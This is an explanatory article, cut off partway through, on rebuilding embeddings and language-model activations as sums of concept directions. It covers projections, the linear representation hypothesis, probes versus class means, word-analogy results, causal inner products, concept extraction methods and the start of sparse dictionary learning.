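# Finding concept directions in an embedding and adding them up to rebuild an encoded state

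## What it means to rebuild an embedding from concept directions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained machine-learning model assigns to an input, such as a word, a sentence or an image. For a given model, the list always has the same length, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each embedding is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Training sets the numbers. Nobody chooses what each one represents, and a single number usually doesn't represent anything a person could name. Models that work in layers, such as language models, produce a new vector at every layer, and a vector taken from inside the model is called an activation. The embedding or activation that an input produces is that input's encoded state.

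Single coordinates are hard to interpret, but directions sometimes have a clear meaning. In many embedding spaces, the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same vector for every country, and the step from a masculine noun to its feminine counterpart is similarly consistent. So one might try to rebuild an encoded state by finding the vector for each concept, working out how much of each to include for a given input, and adding them up. If the sum equals the original vector, the concepts fully account for it, at least arithmetically.

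### Directions, projections and angles

Comparing an encoded state $x$ with a direction $d$ starts from the dot product $x \cdot d$: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add the results. The length of a vector, $\|x\|$, is the square root of its dot product with itself. The projection of $x$ onto $d$ is the part of $x$ that lies along $d$:

$$\text{proj}_d(x) = \frac{x \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

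Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only where the two arrows point:

$$\cos(x, d) = \frac{x \cdot d}{\|x\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. With $x = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the projection of $x$ onto $d$ is $(3, 0)$ and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling $x$ doubles the projection but does not change the cosine.

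These formulas assume that Euclidean angles are meaningful in an embedding space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) points out that a language model's training gives no reason to think so. At its last step, the model scores each candidate word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the context vectors by its inverse transpose, leaves every score unchanged but can change the angles between word vectors. Two directions can therefore be orthogonal in one version of the model and nearly parallel in another that makes identical predictions.

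### The additive model

Written out, the proposal is

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i + r$$

$x$ is the encoded state, and $b$ is a constant vector, often the average embedding. There are $m$ concepts. Each $d_i$ is a concept direction, and its coefficient $z_i$ is the amount of that concept in this input. The coefficient can be 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no concept, and any number for a matter of degree, such as how favourable a film review is. A concept with several values, such as colour, can have one direction per value, with coefficient 1 for the value present. The terms before $r$ make up the additive reconstruction, and the residual $r$ is the difference between $x$ and that reconstruction.

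The formula restricts which embeddings it can fit only because $b$ and the $d_i$ are the same for every input. If the directions could change with each input, the formula could fit any vector. The usual measure of success is explained variance, $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared lengths of the residuals to the summed squared distances of the embeddings from their mean, with both sums taken over the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using the mean alone scores 0.

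### Three claims that come apart

People who say that a model "represents a concept linearly" may mean any of three things. The first is that the concept contributes a fixed direction, so changing only the concept's value moves $x$ by the same vector whatever else the input contains. The second is that the concept is linearly readable, meaning that some vector $w$ and number $c$ make $w \cdot x + c$, called a linear readout or linear probe, close to the concept's value. The third and most demanding is that the whole state has an additive reconstruction, with little left in $r$.

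*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives separate mathematical definitions for representing concepts and reading them out. "Linear representation" requires the activation to equal a weighted sum of fixed directions exactly, with no residual. "Linear accessibility" further requires that linear probes can recover the coefficients. Even when both hold, the direction that writes a concept into the vector need not be the direction that reads it out. The paper illustrates this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. To add numbers to this example, let each unit of "cat" contribute $(1, 0)$ and each unit of "happy" contribute $(1, 1)$. An input with 2 units of cat and 3 of happy then has the state $(5, 3)$. Projecting that state onto the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" also has a component in that direction. The readout $(1, -1)$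 is orthogonal to "happy", so it recovers the correct value, $5 - 3 = 2$.

With a third concept in the same plane, a linear readout can no longer recover each concept exactly. Suppose the three concept directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and only one concept is present at a time, in some positive amount. The state is always an exact sum, and a non-linear rule can recover the concept and its amount by finding which arrow the state lies on and measuring the state's length. A linear readout cannot do this because the three arrows add to zero, so if it returns 0 on two of them, it must also return 0 on the third. This is a small case of superposition, in which a space stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal. It works because few concepts are present at once. If all three appeared together in equal amounts, the state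 would be the zero vector, the same as for an input with none of them. Garg and colleagues proved that linear readout also needs more dimensions than non-linear recovery in high-dimensional spaces. With $k$ concepts present at a time, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as $k^2$ for linear readout and roughly in proportion to $k$ for non-linear recovery.

A concept can also be perfectly readable and explain almost none of the variance. Suppose the second coordinate is +1 for questions and −1 for statements, while the first is +10 or −10 for some unrelated reason. The second coordinate identifies questions perfectly, but rebuilding the states from the question direction alone always leaves a residual of length 10, so $R^2$ is $1 - 100/101$, about 1%. If we shrink the first axis by a factor of ten so that both coordinates vary equally, which is called whitening, the same concept explains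 half the variance. The concept is still perfectly readable, as it would be after any invertible linear change of the space. The share of variance it explains, however, depends on a choice of scale, and by Park and colleagues' argument, training may not have fixed that choice.

A sum can also rebuild a state well from directions that mean nothing. Any two directions in the plane that are not parallel will rebuild every vector in it with no residual. If "cat" is $(1, 0)$ and "happy" is $(0, 1)$, the state $(3, 1)$ is 3 times "cat" plus 1 times "happy". It is also 2 times $(1, 1)$ plus 1 times $(1, -1)$, and neither of those directions stands for a concept. In $d$ dimensions, any $d$ linearly independent directions will do the same. A small residual is therefore evidence that the directions are meaningful only if there are fewer directions than dimensions, the concept values fix the coefficients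 in advance, or the residual is measured on inputs left out of the fit.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gave a subtler case. A model encodes coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes, so six directions are enough. A method that can learn more than six may instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape in its data. Both sets rebuild the nine states perfectly. But if blue triangles are left out of the fit, the six-direction set still gives their location as blue plus triangle, while the set with one direction per coloured shape has no direction for them and no rule for making one.

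### Word arithmetic and its critics

The idea that meanings add became famous through word2vec, Google software that learns an embedding vector for each word by training the vector to predict nearby words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" gives a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. On a standard set of such analogies, the paper's 300-dimensional models got between 47% and 61% right, with the three input words excluded from the possible answers.

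The additive model explains why this could work. If "Madrid" is the sum of a Spain part and a capital-city part, and "Paris" is the sum of a France part and the same capital-city part, then subtracting "Spain" and adding "France" turns "Madrid" into "Paris". Anything else the two cities' embeddings share carries over too, even if no one has found a direction for it. A successful analogy therefore supports the claim that each concept makes a fixed contribution, but it doesn't show how large the residual is.

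Mikolov and colleagues also added word vectors without subtracting anything. "Vietnam" plus "capital" landed nearest to "Hanoi". "Russian" plus "river" came close to "Volga River", the example that people remember, although "Moscow" came closer still. They explained the effect from the training objective. The model's probability for a context word $c$ near a word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(v'_c \cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the embedding of $w$ and $v'_c$ is a second vector that the model keeps for $c$ as a context word. Putting a sum of two embeddings into that formula gives

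$$\exp\big(v'_c \cdot (v_1 + v_2)\big) \;\propto\; p(c \mid w_1)\; p(c \mid w_2)$$

Adding vectors multiplies context distributions, and a product is large only where both factors are large. The sum therefore behaves like a logical AND, pointing towards a word or phrase whose contexts suit both "Russian" and "river". This is a reason to expect addition to work for words whose contexts combine this way. Addition doesn't help with "Boston Globe", a newspaper whose contexts have little to do with globes, and Mikolov and colleagues gave such phrases their own vectors.

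Reported accuracy depended heavily on the choice of analogies. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, ran a published set of Google's vectors through the standard test and found accuracy of 91% on comparatives ("young" to "younger") but 29% on turning adjectives into adverbs. Accuracy was 1% on 190 analogies adapted from SAT examinations. Even for the famous example, "man is to woman as king is to what", only two of the ten best-scoring answers were both feminine and singular. Church's main objection was that the test was far from a random sample of analogies. Every word in it appeared in at least two of the four positions, so 905 words covered all possible answers, and a method designed to cheat by exploiting such regularities scored 98.7%.

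Other word vectors showed the same fragility. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another embedding method of that period, scored 75% on early analogy tests but under 30% on a larger, more varied test from 2016. These systems are now outdated, but they did represent some relations as directions, and researchers went on to look for such directions inside language models.

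### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised in machine learning. It holds that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that a network represents several features at once by a weighted sum of their directions. "Feature" is the usual word in this literature for what a model represents, whether or not a person would recognise it as a concept. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Most of the work they sorted uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools and does not test it.

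The name "linear representation hypothesis" covers several hypotheses. Chris Olah, one of its original proponents, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had confused two ideas. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that features present together add and a stronger feature is the same vector scaled up. He thought the second idea was much deeper, and it allows a single feature to occupy several dimensions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also treats the weighted sum as central. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), there was still no agreed formulation by March 2026. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

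Smith's distinction between a weak and a strong form of the claim is still used. In the weak form, networks represent some features as directions; in the strong form, they represent all features that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later wrote that the essay's title should have dropped the "could be". Lee and colleagues list results that contradict the strong form, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as one the claim never covered. Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also describe a 2023 experiment that shows how much the definition of a feature matters. In a small network trained on moves of the board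 game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes increasingly strong properties that linear directions might have, up to "decomposability", in which a representation splits into linearly independent features. Additive reconstruction requires something close to this, but decomposability cannot hold for a full set of features in superposition, because a space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors.

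The weak form is not enough to rebuild an encoded state, because a handful of genuine directions may account for only 1% of the vector. The strong form is not necessary if, on the inputs being studied, enough of the vector comes from features that do add. Even the strong form would not guarantee that the state can be rebuilt from *concepts*, because, as Smith observed, a network could store everything as directions and still use many that mean nothing to a person.

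### The steps of the task

1. Find directions for concepts that come with labelled examples, for instance by training linear probes or by subtracting one group's average embedding from another's.
2. Find directions without labels, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time.
3. Check that the data and the number of dimensions allow anyone to recover the concepts at all.
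4. Fit the directions on some combinations of concept values and rebuild the embeddings of held-out combinations, those left out of the fit.
5. Put the rebuilt vector back into the model in place of the original and see whether the model still behaves as it did.
6. Test whether the directions are the right ones, given that wrong ones can produce an equally good sum.
7. Allow more than one direction for concepts whose values lie along a curve.
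8. Deal with concepts that change each other's contribution, so that no fixed set of arrows, one per concept value, adds up correctly.

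## Finding directions for labelled concepts

Suppose someone has a few hundred sentences labelled by language and tone, and the model's state for each one. Several simple procedures can turn this data into concept directions using only averages or a linear fit. These procedures often produce different vectors from the same data, so the choice between them depends on whether the direction will be used to read a concept, rebuild states or change what the model does.

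### Means and probes

The simplest procedure subtracts one average from another. If $P$ is the set of states for inputs with the concept and $N$ the set for inputs without it, the difference of class means is

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

This vector's length is meaningful as well as its direction, because the vector is the average change in the state from inputs without the concept to inputs with it. In the additive model, its coefficient can therefore be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

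Researchers also often treat the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe as the concept's direction. Logistic regression is the usual method for yes-no concepts. Another method, linear discriminant analysis, has a formula that makes the comparison with class means easy:

$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two class means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, which describes how the coordinates vary together among inputs with the same label. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, $\Sigma^{-1}$ would only change the length of the difference of means, and the probe would point in the same direction as that difference. Otherwise the probe and the difference of means can point in quite different directions.

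Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, are the weights of linear probes. To get the vector for "striped", a linear classifier is trained to separate a network's activations at one layer for images of striped things from those for random images. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues used such vectors to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a concept. For an image the network labels as a zebra, the dot product of the "striped" vector with the gradient of the zebra score gives the rate at which that score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". This measurement doesn't require that "striped" contributes this vector to the activation.

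### Several concepts at once

With labels for several concepts, averaging can give a direction for every value of every concept. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, subtracted the overall mean from each image embedding and then averaged all the embeddings that share a value. For value $j$ of concept $i$, the direction is

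$$u_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|S_{i,j}|}\sum_{c \in S_{i,j}} \big(x_c - \bar{x}\big)$$

where $c$ is a combination of concept values, $x_c$ is its embedding, $\bar{x}$ is the mean embedding and $S_{i,j}$ is the set of combinations in which concept $i$ has value $j$. The "red" direction, for example, is the average centred embedding of every red object, whatever its shape, size or position.

This works on a complete grid, in which every combination occurs equally often. Red objects then include each shape in the same proportions as the whole dataset, so the shape contributions average out to a constant, which centring removes. Four concepts with ten values each make 10,000 combinations but need only 40 vectors.

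Centring also removes an ambiguity. Adding the same vector to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction leaves all the sums unchanged, so the data alone don't determine the "red" vector. Centring makes the directions of each concept average to zero, so the "red" vector describes red relative to the average colour.

Uselis and colleagues applied the formula to embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models. They kept only the part of the space that linear probes for the concepts use, and whitened it. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance there, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The additive part is therefore real, but even in this reduced space the residual holds 40% to 60% of the variance.

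Real collections seldom form a complete grid, and one input may have any number of attributes. Least squares handles both. Put a 1 or a 0 in a table $A$ for each attribute that each input has or lacks, with one row per input, and stack the corresponding embeddings as the rows of $U$. Then look for a matrix $X$ such that

$$AX = U$$

Each row of $X$ is the direction for one attribute, and each row of the equation sets an input's embedding equal to the sum of the directions for the attributes present. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (2023) set up the problem this way for users of a film-rating site, with gender, age and occupation as the attributes. There are normally more inputs than attributes, so no $X$ fits exactly. The solution $X = A^{+}U$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, minimises the total squared residual. When several $X$ fit equally well, this solution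 is the smallest of them.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used this method on sentences, words and user profiles. The sentences came from requests to a dialogue system, and each had three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the concepts "location", "theater name" and "genre". For words, the concepts were roots and suffixes, so "weightily" is "weight" plus "y" plus "ly". They tested the directions by using them to predict embeddings for combinations left out of the fit.

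The quality of the directions depends on the table. Guo and colleagues suspected that some of their errors came from overlapping labels, since a cinema's name can indicate its location. If an attribute missing from the table tends to occur with a listed one, least squares will put part of the missing attribute's contribution into the listed attribute's direction.

### A direction that reads well and adds badly

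Neuroscientists who trained classifiers on brain recordings found that the weights that best read out a signal can differ from what the signal adds to the recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave an example with two sensors. The first measures a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second measures only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$, but the signal adds $(1, 0)$ to the recordings. The second sensor gets a large weight because it cancels the disturbance, so a surgeon who used the weights as a map of brain function could operate in the wrong place.

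Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the signal's contribution a pattern. They also gave a numerical case in which the filter is even more misleading. Two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so they differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class the coordinates are negatively correlated, with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

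The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it puts twice as much weight on the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class by itself. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second.

A filter can be turned into a pattern. For a set of filters $W$ with outputs $\hat{s} = W^{\top}x$, Haufe and colleagues proved that the corresponding patterns are

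$$A = \Sigma_x W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the outputs. (This $A$ is a matrix of directions, not the table of attributes above.) With equally large classes, the covariance of all the data in their example has 3.27 in the top left corner instead of 1.02. Multiplying it by $(1, 2)$ gives $(2.67, 0)$, which lies along the first axis, as it should. The formula is itself a least-squares fit of the data to the probe's outputs.

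In that example the difference of means is also correct, because the noise has nothing to do with the class. Once two concepts are correlated in the data, it too goes wrong. Take an invented model with two-dimensional states, in which being French adds $(2, 0)$ to a sentence's state and being formal adds $(2, 2)$. An informal English sentence has the state $(0, 0)$. The dataset has eight sentences:

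| Sentence | State | Number in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Informal English | $(0, 0)$ | 3 |
| Formal English | $(2, 2)$ | 1 |
| Informal French | $(2, 0)$ | 1 |
| Formal French | $(4, 2)$ | 3 |

The French sentences have mean $(3.5, 1.5)$ and the English ones $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the difference of means is $(3, 1)$. This difference contains the French contribution plus half of the formal contribution, because formality is 50 percentage points more common among the French sentences.

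A probe for French gives a different direction. Its weights are $(0.5, -0.5)$, because half the first coordinate minus half the second is exactly 1 for every French sentence and 0 for every English one. These weights point along $(1, -1)$, at right angles to the formal contribution, just as the "cat" readout was at right angles to "happy". The true contribution $(2, 0)$ lies between the other two directions.

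We can compare the candidate directions by adding each one to the formal English sentence, at $(2, 2)$, to try to translate it. The correct result is $(4, 2)$. To make the comparison fair, we scale the probe's direction so that adding it raises the probe's output by 1. A second probe, equal to half the second coordinate, measures formality.

| Vector added | Result | French reading | Formal reading |
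|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution, $(2, 0)$ | $(4, 2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of means, $(3, 1)$ | $(5, 3)$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Probe direction, $(1, -1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 1 | 0.5 |

All three vectors move the French reading from 0 to 1, so testing French alone can't distinguish them. The errors appear only in the formal reading, where the difference of means makes the sentence too formal and the probe direction removes half its formality.

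The filter-to-pattern formula still gives the wrong direction for French when applied to the French probe alone. It returns the difference of means, $(3, 1)$, because it assigns to French everything in the state that varies with the French reading. When applied to both probes together, it returns the correct directions, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. Least squares with a column for each concept also gets both right, as does averaging over a dataset with equal numbers of the four kinds of sentence. All three methods need labels for formality. Someone who had labelled only the language would get $(3, 1)$ from least squares and have no sign that it was wrong.

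If random noise of equal size in every direction is added to the states, the best linear probe starts to use formality as extra evidence that a sentence is French, because formal sentences in this dataset are more likely to be French. As the noise grows, the probe's direction turns from $(1, -1)$ towards $(3, 1)$. A probe's direction therefore depends on the noise and on which concepts happen to occur together, even if French always contributes the same vector.

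### Matched pairs and the choice of right angle

Comparing inputs that differ in only one concept also avoids the problem. In the example, each French sentence's vector minus that of its English translation in the same tone is exactly $(2, 0)$, however many formal sentences there are. Park and colleagues define a concept using such counterfactual pairs. "King" and "queen" are a pair for the concept male-to-female, and "king" and the French "roi" for English-to-French. A concept has a linear representation among the word vectors if the differences within its pairs all point the same way, and the average difference estimates that direction.

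The dot product that scores each word at the model's output involves two spaces, one of context vectors $\lambda(x)$ and one of word vectors $\gamma(y)$. Subtracting the scores of two words gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The difference of the two word vectors therefore acts as a probe on contexts. Its dot product with a context vector measures how much more likely the model is to produce the feminine word than the masculine one. Park and colleagues note that the pair difference does not pick up correlated concepts, as an ordinary probe could if, for instance, the French text in its training data were mostly about men.

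Changing a context so that the model prefers "queen" requires adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$. For a concept $W$, this vector is a direction $\bar{\lambda}_W$ in the context space, separate from the word-space direction $\bar{\gamma}_W$. If $W$ is gender, adding $\bar{\lambda}_W$ should favour feminine words without also favouring, say, French ones. In general, this requires $\bar{\lambda}_W \cdot \bar{\gamma}_W > 0$ and $\bar{\lambda}_W \cdot \bar{\gamma}_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and English-to-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

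A causal inner product relates concept directions in the word space to those in the context space. An inner product multiplies two vectors to give a number, and it determines which vectors are orthogonal. The ordinary dot product is one choice, and $v^{\top}Mv'$ is another for any symmetric matrix $M$ that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues required $M$ to make causally separable concepts orthogonal. They proved that, given enough such concepts, multiplying a concept's word-space direction by this $M$ gives its context-space direction, so $\bar{\lambda}_W = M\bar{\gamma}_W$.

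The French example shows the same thing in miniature. The contributions $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ are 45 degrees apart by the dot product. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

they become orthogonal, and multiplying the French contribution by $M$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, the weights of the French probe. If the four kinds of sentence were equally common, the inverse covariance of the states would be exactly four times this matrix.

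Park and colleagues also used an inverse covariance. They assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French barely helps predict whether it is masculine. Under that assumption, $M = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ is a valid choice. Measuring angles with this $M$ is the same as whitening the word vectors and then using the ordinary dot product. But their conditions leave as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and they had no principle for choosing their values. Near-orthogonality under this inner product supports their assumption, but nobody could have found it by measuring angles between the raw vectors.

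Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average difference of the other pairs far better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. Most concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, except in related groups such as verb forms. When the researchers added the male-to-female direction to the context "Long live the" with increasing strength, "queen" overtook "king", which eventually dropped out of the five most likely next words. These results cover only the last step of the model, and the researchers left the intermediate layers to later work.

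### Extracting concepts that add

If a concept direction is meant for sums, one can make adding up a condition for finding it. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call a set of concept vectors compositional if the vector for two concepts together is a positively weighted sum of the separate vectors:

$$R(c_i \cup c_j) = w_i R(c_i) + w_j R(c_j), \qquad w_i, w_j > 0$$

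The weights do not have to be 1. CLIP embeddings of bird photographs show why such a condition is needed. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, produced one direction for white birds and one for small birds, but the images closest to the sum of the two directions were not small white birds.

Class means from labels did much better. For images of single objects, the means for colours were roughly orthogonal to the means for shapes, while the means for red and blue were not orthogonal to each other. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into an algorithm, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), which needs no labels, only the number of attributes (such as colour and shape), the number of values for each, and the dimension of the subspace for each:

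1. Start with a random subspace and project all the embeddings into it.
2. Cluster the projected embeddings by direction, and treat each cluster's centre as a concept.
3. Adjust the subspace so that the clusters become tighter and further apart, while keeping their centres close to the centres of the same clusters in the full space.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The clusters are now the values of one attribute.
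5. Remove this subspace from every embedding and begin again for the next attribute.

Step 5 guarantees that concepts of different attributes are orthogonal, and step 2 allows concepts within one attribute to have any angle between them.

Stein and colleagues compared CCE with several older methods on three small datasets with known concepts: simple objects (CLEVR), birds (CUB) and true or false statements (Truth). The embeddings came from CLIP and, for text, from Llama-2 13B. The table's first measure is the average length of the residual after rebuilding each embedding from the vectors of its true concepts, using the best non-negative coefficients. The second, average precision, measures how well scores for two separate concepts predict their combination, with 1 being a perfect score.

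| Directions | Residual: CLEVR | CUB | Truth | Precision: CLEVR | CUB | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means from labels | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Best older method | 3.367 | 0.472 | 3.708 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.551 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE left the smallest residual of the unsupervised methods on each dataset. Its vectors also matched the class means best, with an average cosine of 0.99 on CLEVR, 0.77 on birds and 0.80 on statements. The best older methods reached 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69. But CCE was slightly worse than an older method at predicting combinations of concepts on birds and statements, and the labelled means did far better than both on those datasets. On the statements, CCE left a smaller residual than the labelled means but predicted combinations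 less well, so a smaller residual again didn't mean better directions.

The orthogonality requirement is also stricter than the definition. In the invented model, the French and formal directions are 45 degrees apart and still add perfectly, but CCE would have to split the space between them differently. Stein and colleagues proved a link between composing and orthogonality, but they assumed that the vectors for combinations are drawn from a spherical normal distribution, which is a strong assumption for real embeddings. Near-orthogonality is common in practice. Uselis and colleagues found average cosines of about 0.1 between directions from different concepts in pretrained image models, including models newer than those Stein and colleagues used, compared with 0.32 in a model with random weights.

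### Concepts in a hierarchy

Many labels are nested. For example, Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions such as "part of Japan" in the intermediate layers of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The study covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the facts the models answered correctly.

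Sakata and colleagues' method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses the model's computation as well as the positions of the states. Given "Osaka is part of", the model turns the state at "Osaka" into a later state from which it predicts "Japan". They approximated that step with a linear map, $R(s) = Ws + b$, where $W$ is the average matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one. Running the map backwards from the state of a parent, such as "Japan", gives a direction among the states of children, such as "Osaka". They made a separate map for each level of each hierarchy, training it on some branches and testing it on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

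To read the hierarchy, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's state. To intervene, they subtracted the direction of the true parent from the child's state and added that of another, and counted a success if the new parent became likelier than the old one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| Method | Reading: places | People | Organisations | Intervening: places | People | Organisations |
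|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Linear classifier weights | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

A linear map can recover parent concepts within a domain, even for branches left out of its training. The best results came from maps with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000, so a concept hierarchy takes up much more than one direction. Maps trained in one domain still recovered parent concepts in other domains fairly well, but interventions with them mostly failed there. The directions that affected the answer were specific to the domain. Interventions also worked poorly in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, with success rates as low as 12% for organisms and research topics.

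Sakata and colleagues found that classifier weights changed the model's answers more often than class means did, which seems to contradict the argument about filters and patterns. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier's training data included some of the test examples. More importantly, the test counted only whether the target parent overtook the original, and the French example shows that a probe direction can pass such a test while damaging other concepts. The results are good evidence that the directions influence the answer, but not that adding them leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

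### Choosing a method

A probe is the natural choice for reading a concept, because training makes it cancel whatever would disturb the reading, including the contributions of other concepts where it can. Its test data should break the usual correlations between concepts. For example, if most French sentences in the training data are formal, a probe for French may be detecting formality, so it should also be tested on informal French sentences.

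For rebuilding states, the safest starting point is least squares fitted to all the labelled concepts together. On a complete, balanced grid, factor averaging gives the same answer more simply. The difference of means for a single concept is acceptable only if the other concepts are equally common in both groups. Probe weights shouldn't be added up directly, but someone who has only probes can convert the weights with the formula of Haufe and colleagues, provided they convert correlated probes together.

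Interventions need a direction that changes the target concept without changing the others. The most direct way to find one is to use matched pairs. Pairs of contexts give a direction in the context space, and pairs of words, together with the causal inner product, give one at the model's output. In intermediate layers, a map that follows the model's computation did better on the hierarchies than class means or classifier weights. Whichever direction someone uses, they should measure the other concepts before and after adding it.

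## Finding directions without labels

The methods so far need labels or, for CCE, at least the number of attributes and values. Sparse dictionary learning needs neither. It assumes that each encoded state contains only a few of the many concepts in the data, and it looks for a set of directions from which every state can be rebuilt using only a few. The directions are called atoms, and the set is called a dictionary. A dictionary usually has more atoms than the space has dimensions, to allow for superposition.

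### Sparse dictionary learning

Let the atoms $d_j$ be the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $z_n$ be the list of coefficients for state $x_n$, from which we have already subtracted the mean. Dictionary learning chooses both to minimise

$$\sum_n \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_n - D z_n\|^2 + \lambda \|z_n\|_1\Big), \qquad \|d_j\| \le 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The first term is the squared residual. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients times a number $\lambda$ that the user picks. Ideally the penalty would count the non-zero coefficients, but minimising a count is intractable for large dictionaries. The sum of absolute values is a good substitute because lowering a coefficient from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as lowering one from 5.1 to 5, so coefficients that contribute little go all the way to zero. The limit on the atoms' length is necessary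 because without it, multiplying every atom by ten and dividing every coefficient by ten would cut the penalty to a tenth and leave the reconstructions unchanged.

Since both $D$ and the coefficients are unknown, the classical algorithms alternate:

1. Hold the atoms fixed and find the best coefficients for each state.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed, adjust the atoms to reduce the squared residuals, and rescale any atom that has become too long.
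3. Repeat until the objective stops falling.

Step 2 is the least-squares fit from the labelled case, with estimated coefficients in place of the table of attributes. Each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The combined problem is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

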